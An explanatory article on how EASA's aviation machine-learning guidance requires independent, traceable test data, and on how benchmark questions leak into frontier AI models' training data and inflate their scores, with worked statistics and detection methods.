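# Independent test data in aviation learning assurance and benchmark contamination in frontier AI models

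## What EASA asks of training, validation and test data

Developers test a machine-learning model on examples that they held back during training. If some of those examples were in the training data after all, the score can be too high, because the model may reproduce a stored answer that the developer mistakes for skill. In aviation, a company that wants approval for a system such as a camera that finds runways has to show that its test pictures are independent of its training pictures and that each picture has a known source. By contrast, makers of general-purpose AI models train on text from a large part of the public web, then report scores on tests whose authors have often posted the questions, and sometimes the answers, there.

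The aviation requirement comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft for the European Union and drafts the technical rules they must meet. In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning, with 283 pages of guidance for "applicants", meaning companies seeking approval. The paper covers systems that assist a human or work in a team with one, such as a landing aid that marks the runway for the pilot.

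EASA distinguishes the three data sets standard in machine learning. The learning algorithm uses the training data set to set the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Developers use the validation data set to tune the training and choose between versions of the model. The applicant keeps the test data set out of both steps and uses it to measure the result.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

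Aviation authorities ask for development assurance as well as a final test. Development assurance is planned and systematic work which shows, to an adequate level of confidence, that the developers found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. This works for ordinary software because people write every line to meet a stated requirement, and a reviewer can trace each piece of code back to its requirement.

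A neural network learns its behaviour from training data, so that behaviour cannot be traced to lines of code. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) argues that existing standards, including DO-178 for software and DO-200B for aeronautical data, are inadequate because of this shift from requirements to data. EASA therefore moves much of the scrutiny from code to data sets through learning assurance, a set of planned steps by which the applicant shows that a trained model and the data behind it meet their requirements.

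Engineers usually draw aviation development as a V. On the left leg, they break the aircraft's requirements into requirements for systems and then for components. On the right leg, they test the components, then the systems, then the aircraft. EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), a report from a joint project with Daedalean, a company that builds camera-based flight systems, extends the V into a W to cover machine learning. The applicant first captures requirements for the machine-learning component, then collects and prepares data, plans the training, trains the model and checks the trained model on the test data set. This check is the middle peak of the W. The applicant then converts the trained model into a version that runs on the aircraft's hardware (the inference model), checks this version too, and works up to tests of the full system. Near the end, in a step called "verification of verification",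 the applicant goes back over the data sets and confirms that they met their requirements.

Applicants therefore use the test data set to evaluate the trained model and, later, the inference model, and both results go into the safety assessment of the aircraft system. EASA also asks applicants to quantify a bound on how far performance in service may fall short of performance in development, and to check that bound against the test data. These results are useful only if the test data are what the applicant claims they are.

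### The clauses on data

EASA divides its guidance into objectives, which state what the applicant should achieve, and "anticipated means of compliance", which are methods it expects to accept for showing that an objective is met. Each has a code, which makes it possible to specify exactly who must show what.

Under Objective DA-04, the applicant writes down data quality requirements (DQRs) for all training, testing and verification data before any data are collected. EASA requires the DQRs to cover at least the data's relevance to the intended use, the ability to determine where the data came from, rules for annotation, format and accuracy, traceability through the whole pipeline, protection against corruption, completeness and representativeness, and the level of independence between the training, validation and test data sets. Because the applicant sets the level of independence in advance,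 a reviewer can later check the data against it.

Under the objective, EASA lists properties that the DQRs should describe for each type of data, starting from ED-76A, an existing aviation standard for data processing. The list includes accuracy, resolution, integrity, origin and timeliness, but not independence. This is probably because the other properties belong to a single stream of data, such as altitude readings, while independence is a relation between two sets and was not needed in a standard written for navigation databases. As a result, applicants get less guidance on specifying independence than on specifying, for example, resolution.

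Under Objective DM-06, the applicant splits the data into three separate sets that meet the independence requirements from DA-04. The applicant uses the training and validation sets during training and the test set only for the later checks. EASA pays particular attention to the test set.

The means of compliance under the next objective, DM-07, describe how the applicant can back this up. For traceability (DM-07-4), the applicant should provide an unambiguous path from each data set to the source data, including every intermediate stage, and show that each operation on the data is reproducible. If someone cropped, brightened and relabelled a picture, an assessor should be able to repeat those steps on the original file and get the same result. For independence (DM-07-5), the applicant verifies the three sets against the DQRs, and the requirements on the test set get stricter with criticality,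 a measure of how bad a failure would be. For safety-related applications, the test set must share no data points with the training and validation sets. EASA would also like the test set to consist of real data, with synthetic data for conditions that are hard to photograph, such as those at the edge of the flight envelope.

Objective CM-01 places the collected data, the three data sets behind the final model, and the tools that transformed the data under configuration management. Aviation companies use this practice to identify, version and archive every item that went into a product. An assessor who doubts an overlap claim two years later should therefore be able to retrieve the files and check.

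In its section on checking the trained model (C.3.1.6), EASA adds a point that has no code of its own. A poor result may lead the team to correct the data or change the training settings, and such an iteration "may invalidate the test data set" and force the applicant to build a new one. Suppose the runway detector does badly on the snowy pictures in the test set. The team adds snowy pictures to the training data, retrains, and tests again on the same set. No test picture has entered the training data, so the team still meets the wording of DM-07-5. But it chose its change by looking at the test results, which is what a validation set is for. After a few rounds the model fits the peculiarities of these test pictures, and the score overstates how well it will do on others.

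EASA says only "may" and does not specify how many rounds are too many. It has applicants document the result of the verification, but none of these clauses expressly requires a log of every time the team ran the test set. An assessor would want one, because the stored data look the same however often the team has used them.

### What independence means, and a landing video

EASA's glossary gives "independence" three easily confused meanings. In safety assessment, two functions are independent if a common error is unlikely to make both fail. In assurance, independence means that someone other than the developer of a requirement takes part in checking it, so that the evaluation is objective. Two data sets are independent if they share no items and show "a certain level of statistical independence".

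Aviation asks for independence in both the people who test a model and the data they test it on. A company can have one without the other. A separate test department may evaluate the runway detector on pictures that the training team also used, or the developers may test their own model on data that really is new. Using separate people guards against motivated or careless evaluation, but even careful evaluators can get a score that measures the wrong thing if the test data overlaps with the training data.

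The definition for data has two parts, the absence of common data and statistical independence. Comparing files shows whether two sets share data, but statistical independence is much harder to check. Roughly, it means that knowing what is in one set doesn't help predict what is in the other, beyond what is already known about the conditions both come from. EASA asks only for "a certain level" of it and refers in a footnote to the textbook notion of independent and identically distributed variables.

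DM-07-5 makes the definition slightly less clear. EASA explains independent allocation of the test set there with the phrase "that is to say", followed by the rule that no data point may be in common. Taken alone, this reduces the definition to its first half. But in a note under DA-04, EASA expects the definition, which includes the second half, to be applied strictly at higher criticality. The stricter reading seems better, since the looser one would allow cases that plainly defeat the purpose of the test.

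The following example is illustrative and does not come from EASA, though EASA's use cases include a visual landing guidance system. An aircraft approaches a runway at 70 metres per second while a camera on its nose records 30 frames per second. The aircraft moves a little over two metres between frames. At a distance of two kilometres, the runway appears about 0.1% larger in each frame than in the one before. The light, the clouds and any smudge on the lens stay the same. A two-minute approach gives 3,600 frames, with almost no difference between consecutive ones.

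The engineer shuffles the frames and sends 80 per cent to training, 10 per cent to validation and 10 per cent to test. No frame is in two sets, so a file comparison finds no overlap, and the applicant can truthfully report zero common data points. But there is a 96 per cent chance that the frame just before or just after a given test frame went to training, so nearly every test frame has a near-duplicate in the training data. A model that only stored the training frames and answered with the label of the closest one would score almost perfectly, yet might fail on a different runway, or on the same runway in the evening.

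The remedy is to allocate whole recordings, so that all frames of one landing go to the same set. How much separation is needed depends on what the applicant claims. If the system is for use at a fixed list of airports, it may be enough to put different flights in different sets. If it is supposed to work at airports absent from the training data, the test set should include such airports, and perhaps seasons that are absent too. EASA's requirement that the test data cover the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is supposed to work, supports this. But the test data should also be representative of that domain, so the training and test sets should resemble each other as wholes, although individual test items must not depend on individual training items.

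Traceability makes this checkable. If each frame carries the identifier of its flight, an assessor can quickly see whether frames from one flight appear in more than one set. If someone removed the identifiers during cleaning, the dependence is very hard to find. The order of operations matters too. EASA allows applicants to enlarge a small data set by rotating, flipping or cropping pictures. It describes this under data collection, while the split into three sets is the last step of data management. An engineer who follows that order without thinking could put a photograph in the training set and its mirror image in the test set, making the sets dependent even though they share no files.

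The same note under DA-04 allows the independence requirement to be relaxed for low-criticality applications. Its example is an "acceptable ratio of common data" between the training and validation sets and the test set, but it doesn't specify a ratio. Some relaxation is reasonable, since perfect separation would be expensive and pointless for a tool that sorts maintenance reports. However, the ratio only measures shared items, so it covers only the first half of the definition, and it is zero for the shuffled landing video.

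### Ready-made models

An applicant may reuse an existing model instead of training one. EASA's section on reuse (C.3.1.13) covers commercial off-the-shelf models, which are ready-made products that anyone can buy. Before building such a model into an aircraft system, the applicant assesses whether its intended behaviour and operating conditions match the new use, whether it performs well enough, and whether it has adequate technical documentation. The applicant also has to analyse the model's unused functions and prepare to deactivate them.

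The applicant never trains the model and needs to build only a test data set, so learning assurance objective DM-06, the split into training, validation and test sets, does not apply. DA-04 still applies when the applicant sets requirements for the test data set. DM-07 also applies, including its means of compliance on traceability and independence. For several training objectives, EASA lets the applicant take credit from the supplier's documentation, but the objectives apply in full if that documentation is insufficient.

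EASA does not explain how to show independence in this case. DA-04 lists the level of independence between the training, validation and test data sets, but the applicant now holds only the test set. Verifying that it shares no data point with the training data requires knowing what the training data were, and only the supplier knows that. On this interpretation of the text, which EASA does not itself state, an applicant whose supplier won't disclose the training data cannot show that it has met the requirement.

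An applicant could show that its test set shares no data with the training set, without the supplier's help, by flying its own aircraft and recording new landings after the model's release. Those frames could not be in the training data unless someone later updated the model. The applicant still could not show that it meets the second half of the definition, because the supplier may have trained on thousands of pictures of the same runways, and the applicant cannot tell how close those are to its own frames. EASA applies DA-04 only to the test set, but it seems unlikely that it meant to drop the comparison between sets altogether, because a test set of unknown overlap would undermine the performance evaluation that EASA still requires for these models.

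Transfer learning raises a similar difficulty. The applicant takes a model already trained on one task and trains it further on a smaller data set for a new one. EASA applies all of data management to this case, including DM-06, so the applicant splits its own data into three sets. For the original model, EASA draws attention to documentation, versions and quality assurance. It does not expressly require the new test set to be independent of the original model's training data, though one could read such a requirement into DA-04, which covers "all data required for training". An applicant could separate its own data correctly but start from a model that had already trained on some of the test images, and nothing in the section on transfer learning would point to the problem.

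EASA also allows data whose full history the applicant cannot know. For open-source data or data supplied under contract, the applicant may choose a later stage of the pipeline as the "origin" for traceability and explain how others managed the source up to that point. This is practical, since a weather office, for example, will not provide the history of every thermometer. It also means that the trace can properly end at the supplier.

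### The legal standing of the clauses

None of this is currently binding law. EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives and states that it is not definitive guidance. It can still affect a project, because EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document that settles a particular question between the agency and one applicant.

EASA is preparing the formal rules under task RMT.0742. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a draft of detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, according to its paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The draft responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. On its page for the proposal, EASA says it aims to support the use of AI in the aviation domains that the Act identifies and to provide a framework that other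 domains could adopt later. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, is to apply the general framework to the rules of each domain.

Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. On 10 September, EASA's rulemaking system showed that the agency's responses were still pending and the second proposal was still to come (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, dates the phase that includes this rulemaking to 2024–2027.

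On 3 June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the additions are reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules) and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. Issue 02 remains the latest final version of the data clauses until a final Issue 03 replaces it.

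EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and its American counterpart SAE are also jointly writing an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that contain machine learning. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Companion documents with supporting information and use cases are due in mid-2027. The standard matters for the vaguer clauses because EASA expects to refine its means of compliance for data quality as work on the standard progresses.

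EASA's finished guidance does not cover generative models. Issue 02 covers a narrower range of machine learning and places systems that use large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, in the agency's longer-term roadmap. EASA also does not accept systems that keep learning in service. Large language models are on its research agenda, and Ryan lists a session on them at the agency's AI conference in September 2026. But no applicant today has to show EASA that the test data of such a model were independent, so applying the data clauses to these models is hypothetical.

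### How one exam question can enter training

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any time, and they learn in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text and code taken mostly from the web. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples, human or automated preferences between answers, and tasks to solve. Both stages would count as training for EASA's purposes, so a data clause would need to cover both.

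The counterpart of the test data set is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers use to score and compare models. Typically, people with no connection to the developer wrote it and published it for anyone to use. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in any data from which the model learned. It can happen without anyone cheating, because publishing a benchmark usually puts it on the web, where developers collect training data.

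In an invented multiple-choice question from a pilot's theory exam, an airfield has a pressure altitude of 5,000 feet and an air temperature of 25 °C. The candidate must find the density altitude, which pilots use to judge how much thin air will reduce the climb. The standard temperature at that height is about 5 °C, so the air is 20 degrees too warm. A rule of thumb adds 120 feet to the pressure altitude for each degree, which gives 7,400 feet. A benchmark of several thousand questions includes this one and is published with its answer key.

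The simplest way for a test question to enter the training data is through a crawled web page. The exam board may have put the old paper online years before the benchmark existed. A flying school may explain the question on its website, or a student may post it on a forum and get a reply with the working. Later, the benchmark itself goes on a web page, and the article describing it quotes a few questions. A program that gathers web pages for a pretraining corpus can pick up any of these. A copy of the question alone does limited harm, but the forum reply has the question, the method and the number 7,400 within a few lines. A search for the exact English wording will miss copies that are in Spanish or list the answer options in another order.

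Code repositories are a second way for test questions to enter training data, because developers train models on code as well as prose. People who run benchmarks share their scoring programs, often with a file of every question and correct answer. Others copy and adapt the repository, and store logs of earlier models' answers beside it. These copies stay online even if the original authors remove their file. Someone checking the web portion of a corpus for exam questions might not think to look in a folder of test scripts.

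Synthetic data is harder to trace. Suppose an older model trained on the forum thread, and a different company asks that model to write ten thousand practice problems in aviation theory, then trains its own model on them. One problem gives a pressure altitude of 5,000 feet and a temperature of 24 °C, with 7,280 feet as the answer. The company has never handled the benchmark, and its data does not contain the exact question, but it does contain a neighbouring one, like the neighbouring frames in the landing video. The company can trace the problem only to the older model, because that model's corpus belongs to someone else. Under EASA's concession on external data, an applicant might declare the older model to be the origin, and the trace would then stop before reaching the forum thread.

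Developers also buy data. A vendor may employ pilots to write questions with full solutions, and a pilot in a hurry may copy one from an old exam paper. Or the vendor may license a question bank from the publisher that supplied the benchmark's authors. In either case, the training data can overlap with the benchmark without the vendor or the developer knowing. It is less clear-cut when a developer orders material that resembles a benchmark on which its model does poorly. Even if every question is new, the training data deliberately imitate the test.

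Last, the question can become a reinforcement-learning task. In this kind of post-training, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Exam questions with an answer key suit this method because a program can check the answers. Our density-altitude question might then exist only in a set of tasks, with 7,400 in the checking program and no worked solution anywhere. A developer could search its entire pretraining corpus and truthfully report that the question is not there, even though it had trained the model on that question thousands of times.

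Two related problems are distinct from contamination. The first is a test-time leak: a model that can search the web during the test may find the forum thread, even if its training data is clean. The second occurs when a developer compares twenty versions of a model on the benchmark and releases the best one. The developer has put no question into training but has used the test set as a validation set, which is the situation described in EASA's warning about iteration.

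A requirement for independent test data can also be too strict. Any model that can answer the question has trained on explanations of density altitude, probably with worked examples, as any pilot has. Teaching material resembles exam questions, so a rule against all resemblance would forbid learning the subject. The line between practice and leakage falls somewhere between the textbook chapter and the same problem at 24 °C. EASA would have the applicant set that line beforehand, in the DQRs. There is usually no such document for a benchmark and a pretraining corpus, so people argue about where the line falls after the score is published.

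Developers and outside researchers can respond to contamination in several ways. In decontamination, a developer searches the training data for test items and removes those it finds from the training data or from the test. The benefit depends on the search's recall, which is the share of contaminated items it finds. Items like the Spanish copy and the 24 °C variant lower recall. Outsiders without access to the data can try membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Benchmark authors can write a post-cutoff test, with questions composed after the developer has collected the training data, or keep a private test set, whose questions they withhold from the public and, in the strict case, from the developer as well. However, if the model runs on the developer's own servers, even private questions reach the developer the first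 time anyone uses them.

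## What independence guarantees in theory, and what a leak costs

An applicant who tests a runway detector on a sample of 1,000 pictures wants to know how often it would be right on all the pictures it will process in service. Statistical theory limits how far accuracy on the sample is likely to differ from accuracy in service, but only if the test data set is independent in several respects, which EASA covers in different clauses.

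### The simplest guarantee

The best-known limit is Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963. Score each of n test items 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it doesn't. The measured accuracy is the average over these items. The true accuracy is the average over everything the model could meet in service. If the model does not depend on the items, and each item is an independent draw from service conditions, the probability that the two accuracies differ by τ or more is at most 2e^(−2τ²n). Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, start from the same expression. To turn it into a margin of error, choose a small risk δ of being wrong, set the expression equal to δ and solve for τ:

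τ = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 items and a risk of 5 per cent, ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. Dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. If the detector scores 90% on the test, the applicant can claim a true accuracy between 85.7% and 94.3%, and the method behind that claim fails for at most one test set in twenty. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. (This and the other worked figures below are illustrative arithmetic, except where a source is named.)

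The formula does not depend on the model's size or how it was trained, so it holds equally for a model with ten parameters and one with a trillion. But it requires the following assumptions, each of which corresponds to something in EASA's guidance.

| Assumption | Where EASA secures it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not depend on the test items | DM-06, DM-07-5 | Test pictures are in the training data, or the team tunes the model to its test results |
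| The items are independent of one another | DM-07-2 | All the frames come from a few landings |
| The items reflect service conditions in the right proportions | DM-07-2 and the operational design domain | Every picture shows clear weather |
| The scoring is correct | DM-07-3 | Annotators marked the wrong runway |
| Service conditions have not changed since collection | The timeliness property in DA-04 | The airport has installed new lights |

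Only the first row concerns independence between data sets. The second concerns independence within the test set, which EASA covers under representativeness, where the data should be "independently sampled from the input space". An applicant could therefore satisfy DM-07-5 with 1,000 test frames from ten landings, none of which appear in training. If the detector tends to succeed or fail on a whole landing, those frames carry about as much information as ten independent ones. With n = 10, the margin is 43 points instead of 4.3.

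### Why large models need a bound from the test phase

In Objective LM-04, EASA asks for a bound on any shortfall in service, which it calls a "generalisation bound". The traditional way to get one uses the training data. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to those data, because training fitted the model to them. The bound has to cover every model that training could have produced, so it gets looser as the model family gets more flexible.

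EASA gives an example based on the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit. For a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for a modern neural network, the formula allows a gap of 83 points with a million training pictures and still allows 23 points with 100 million. EASA acknowledges that for large models such bounds are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data. It therefore points to bounds from the testing phase, which do not depend on the model's complexity, and notes that the applicant then needs a large test data set as well as the training data.

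EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), which Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis wrote for the agency, adds a caution about the training-data route. It lists misunderstanding generalisation bounds as a common pitfall, because some measures based on the size of a network's parameters correlate negatively with how well it generalises. An applicant who relied on such a measure could prefer the worse model.

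For the testing-phase route, EASA cites Kenji Kawaguchi. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio, 2017) proves a bound of this kind that covers a list of candidate models at once. The margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 10,000 held-out items and a 10 per cent risk that the bound fails, the formula gives a margin of about 7.9 points for a trillion candidates. (The paper gives 6.94, which is the value for a billion, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) That is a small margin for choosing among so many models, but the bound holds only if the list doesn't depend on the held-out items.

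### What leaked items do to a score

Contamination breaks the first assumption in the table. Let a be the model's accuracy on clean items, c the share of test items that leaked into training, and m the accuracy on the leaked items. If the leaked items would otherwise have been as hard as the rest, then

score = (1 − c)a + cm = a + c(m − a)

If a model's true accuracy is 60% and 10% of the test items leaked, answering 95% of the leaked items correctly raises its score by 0.10 × (95 − 60) = 3.5 points, to 63.5%.

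On a test of 1,000 items, this 3.5-point inflation is smaller than the 4.3-point margin, so an assessor looking only at the score would have no reason to suspect it. Increasing the test to 10,000 items shrinks the margin to 1.4 points but doesn't reduce the inflation, so the applicant reports a wrong number with more confidence.

An assessor usually sees the score and perhaps an estimate of c, but not m. The worst case is that the model got every leaked item right. Then the leaked items contributed c to the score, and the accuracy on the clean items is

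(score − c) / (1 − c)

In the example, this is (0.635 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 59.4%, slightly below the true 60% because the model missed a few of the leaked items. If the leak had not raised the score, the clean accuracy would equal the 63.5% score, so the assessor can place it between 59.4% and 63.5% before allowing for sampling error.

The same leak inflates the score far more on a hard test. A model that can solve 5% of a set of research problems scores 14% if a tenth of them leaked and m is 95%, nearly three times its real ability. A model with 99% accuracy gains less than a point, but even that matters in a safety assessment, which uses the failure rate. If the model answers every leaked item correctly, the measured failure rate is (1 − c) times the true one, so leaking half the test set halves the measured failure rate.

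This also gives applicants a way to choose the "acceptable ratio of common data" that EASA allows for low-criticality applications without specifying a number. If an applicant expects an accuracy of about 60% and can tolerate one percentage point of inflation, the ratio must stay below 1/40, or 2.5%, assuming the worst case for m. It would be sensible to include this calculation in the DQRs before data collection begins.

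### Why removing the leaks you find may not be enough

Suppose a developer's search of the training data raises no false alarms, flags a share f of the test, and has recall r. The truly contaminated share is then f/r, and the share that the search missed is

f/r − f = f(1 − r)/r

If the search flags 5% of the items and has a recall of 50%, another 5% of the original test is still contaminated. The table shows how much contamination remains at other levels of recall when the search flags the same 5%. The last column assumes that the developer drops the flagged items from the test and that a is 60% and m is 95%, as before.

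| Recall of the search | Contaminated items missed (share of original test) | Inflation left in the cleaned score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% | 0.2 points |
| 50% | 5% | 1.8 points |
| 20% | 20% | 7.4 points |
| 10% | 45% | 16.6 points |

A report that "we found and removed 5%" could describe an almost clean test or one that is nearly half contaminated. The figure is useful only alongside the search's measured recall, the share of copies it finds, which developers can estimate by planting known copies.

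A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret for the same reason. If its recall is 50%, it would miss all of five leaked items only 3% of the time, so an empty result suggests very few leaks. If its recall is 1%, it would still have a 5% chance of finding nothing among almost 300 leaked items. Both calculations assume that the search misses items at random. In practice it probably misses particular kinds, such as every translation, and its average recall is then a poor guide to how well it detects them.

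### Wearing out a test set without sharing any data

The first assumption also fails when a developer uses the test set to choose between models, even if no test item was in training. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report with Daedalean, warns that evaluating several models on the test set invalidates the guarantee unless teams carefully control the process.

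If the team fixed its list of candidates in advance, the correction is easy. Each of the k models could give a misleading result, so the applicant replaces δ with δ/k in the formula. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 items, the margin widens only from 4.3 to 7.3 points.

The correction fails when the team uses earlier results to decide what to try next. If 1,000 programs answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random, each has a true accuracy of 50%, and the luckiest will score about 55%, within the 7.3-point margin. The team could then build one more program that reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 1,000. This program would score about 79% on the test but only 50% on new questions.

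The team has tested only 1,001 programs, and the gap is 29 points. Counting only those programs gives the wrong margin because the last one was not on a list drawn up beforehand. Kawaguchi and colleagues show that if a search uses the held-out results, the count must include every model the search could have reached, not just the ones it did reach. Here the team could have reversed any subset of the 1,000 programs, which makes 2^1000 possible votes and a margin of 59 points, which is correct but too wide to be useful.

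Dwork and colleagues describe a more practical way to count, based on how much the team learned. If all the feedback the team got from the test fits into k bits, at most 2^k histories could have led to the final model. By this count, the risk EASA warns about in iteration depends heavily on the form of the feedback. Ten rounds that return only "pass" or "fail" allow 1,024 histories, and the margin is again 7.3 points. Ten rounds that return the exact score on 1,000 items allow about 10^30 histories, and the margin is 19 points. A team that looks at the individual pictures it got wrong, as the snow example assumed, learns much more. An assessor who wants to keep a test set usable over several rounds should therefore ask what the developers saw, as well as how often they ran the test.

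### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues also propose a method, which they call Thresholdout, for reusing a held-out set safely. The developer can do anything with the training data but reaches the held-out set only through a program, which works as follows:

1. The developer submits a model, and the program computes its average score on the training set and on the held-out set.
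2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as one point with a little random noise added, the program returns the training average. The developer learns only that the model is not overfitting.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out average plus random noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing any one person's record. Here, test items take the place of people. Because no single item has much influence on the answers, the developer cannot fit a model to particular items. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the developer overfits fewer times than roughly the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats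 this quadratic limit as a weakness and proposes a program that returns only yes or no.

These results describe growth rates, and the constants are large. For 1,000 models, a budget of ten, a margin of five points and a risk of 5 per cent, the developer needs about 69 million test items under the constants in the published theorem. A list of 1,000 models fixed in advance would need about 2,100. The method probably works with far fewer items in practice, because the theorem covers a developer who is doing everything possible to overfit, and Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that they preferred simple constants to tight ones. But an aviation applicant with a few thousand test pictures could not cite this theorem as a guarantee.

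Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt addressed the narrower problem of public leaderboards. Their algorithm, the Ladder, shows a contestant a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Contestants therefore learn almost nothing from most submissions. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) notes that the proof depends on the length of the record of answers, the same idea as counting histories. The Ladder protects the accuracy of the best score on the leaderboard but doesn't try to score every submission accurately.

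### What happened when researchers rebuilt two test sets

The vote of random programs shows what reuse can do in the worst case. To see what it does in practice, researchers have looked at CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs used for about a decade to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The original CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 pictures, so its sampling error explains little of the drop there.

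Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to slightly harder pictures in the new test, rather than to repeated selection on the old one. If repeated selection had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because researchers had selected them after years of reusing the old test. Instead, models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one, usually by a larger margin.

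Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explained much of the remaining puzzle for ImageNet. The replicators had matched old and new pictures by how often human annotators agreed with the label. With only a few annotators per picture, some pictures got a high agreement rate by luck and were harder than they looked. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point accuracy drop unexplained.

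This is reassuring about reuse, at least when many teams each look at one overall score, but less so about the third assumption in the table. Competent researchers tried to draw a new sample from the same population, and the sample differed enough that scores fell by more than ten points. An aviation applicant who collects a second test data set could see a similar drop even without a leak.

### Shared sources, authors and templates

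Two data sets with no items in common can still be statistically dependent, as the shuffled frames of the landing video are. The same problem occurs in text, where it is harder to see.

An examiner might write 500 questions on aviation theory. A data vendor buys 400 for training, and the other 100 go into a benchmark. No question is in both sets, but the examiner likes round numbers and tends to make the correct option the longest. A model trained on the 400 can learn these habits and use them to answer the other 100, without learning any more about aviation theory.

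Templates have a stronger effect. If the examiner writes one density-altitude problem and changes the numbers to make twenty, some versions may end up in training and others in the test. The leak formula still applies, with c as the share of test items whose template appears in training. If c is 40% and the model scores 80% on those items instead of 60%, the score rises by 8 points, while a search for items that appear in both sets correctly finds none. Templates also reduce the information the test provides. If a model tends to get all versions of a problem right or all of them wrong, 1,000 questions from 50 templates give about as much information as 50 independent questions, and the margin is 19 points.

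Such sharing inflates the score if the claim is that the model understands density altitude, but not if the claim is that it can pass this examiner's future papers. In the second case, the examiner's habits are part of the service conditions, so a model that exploits them will do well.

### A model with no defined operating domain

The true accuracy in Hoeffding's inequality is an average over service conditions, so someone has to define those conditions. EASA requires this through the operational design domain, which lists operating parameters such as altitude and time of day with their ranges and distribution. To check completeness, EASA suggests, for example, dividing the input space into boxes along these parameters and counting the data points in each box. The certification company TÜV Austria takes a similar approach. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues,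 2025) requires a precise statistical definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain. It lists inadequate domain definitions and data leakage among the common pitfalls found in audits.

Nobody has defined the population of requests that a general-purpose model receives, so nobody can draw an independent sample from that population. Users ask for legal advice, poems and bug fixes, and the mixture changes from month to month. EASA admits that even for a single camera, it is impossible to codify every background an image might have.

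The accuracy of such a model depends on the mix of requests it receives. Suppose it gets 90% of exam questions and 50% of open-ended requests right. Its accuracy is then 78% for users whose requests are 70% exam questions, and 62% for users whose requests are 30% exam questions. This 16-point difference is larger than the effect of most of the leaks considered above, and searching the training data would not reveal it.

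A benchmark score can still estimate how a model would do on further questions written by the same procedure, provided that the procedure is consistent and the model saw neither the benchmark questions nor anything that depends on them. With 1,000 questions, the score is within 4.3 points of what the model would get on those further questions, at the usual 5 per cent risk of error. Applying the estimate to users' questions requires a separate argument that they resemble the benchmark's, and benchmark developers often deliberately make them differ by dropping questions that current models find easy.

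A company that wants to use a general-purpose model for one job can define a domain for that job. For example, it might spend several months collecting real questions that pilots ask a maintenance desk, decide in advance how to sample them, and have engineers write the correct answers. It could then meet the third assumption in the table. The first would still depend on whether similar questions and answers were in the supplier's training data.

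## Searching the training corpus for test questions

A developer who holds the training corpus can look for the test questions in it. The search needs a rule for what counts as a match, and the methods differ mainly in that rule. The density-altitude question from the pilot's exam shows how each one behaves. Suppose it reads: "An airfield has a pressure altitude of 5,000 feet and an air temperature of 25 °C. What is the density altitude?" Four pages in the corpus bear on it:

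- an exact copy, with the answer of 7,400 feet underneath
- a paraphrase: "It is 25 °C at a field whose pressure altitude is 5,000 ft. Find the density altitude."
- a Spanish translation, which begins "Un aeródromo tiene una altitud de presión de 5.000 pies"
- a forum reply that never quotes the question: "That's 20 degrees above standard, so add 20 times 120 feet and you get 7,400."

### Matching runs of words

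The oldest method looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The developer lists every run in every test question, keeps the list in memory and reads through the corpus once, checking each run against the list. This produces a list of pages and the questions they match. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the two best-known rules, both from OpenAI, which counted any shared run of 13 words as contamination for GPT-3 in 2020 and any shared string of 50 characters for GPT-4 in 2023.

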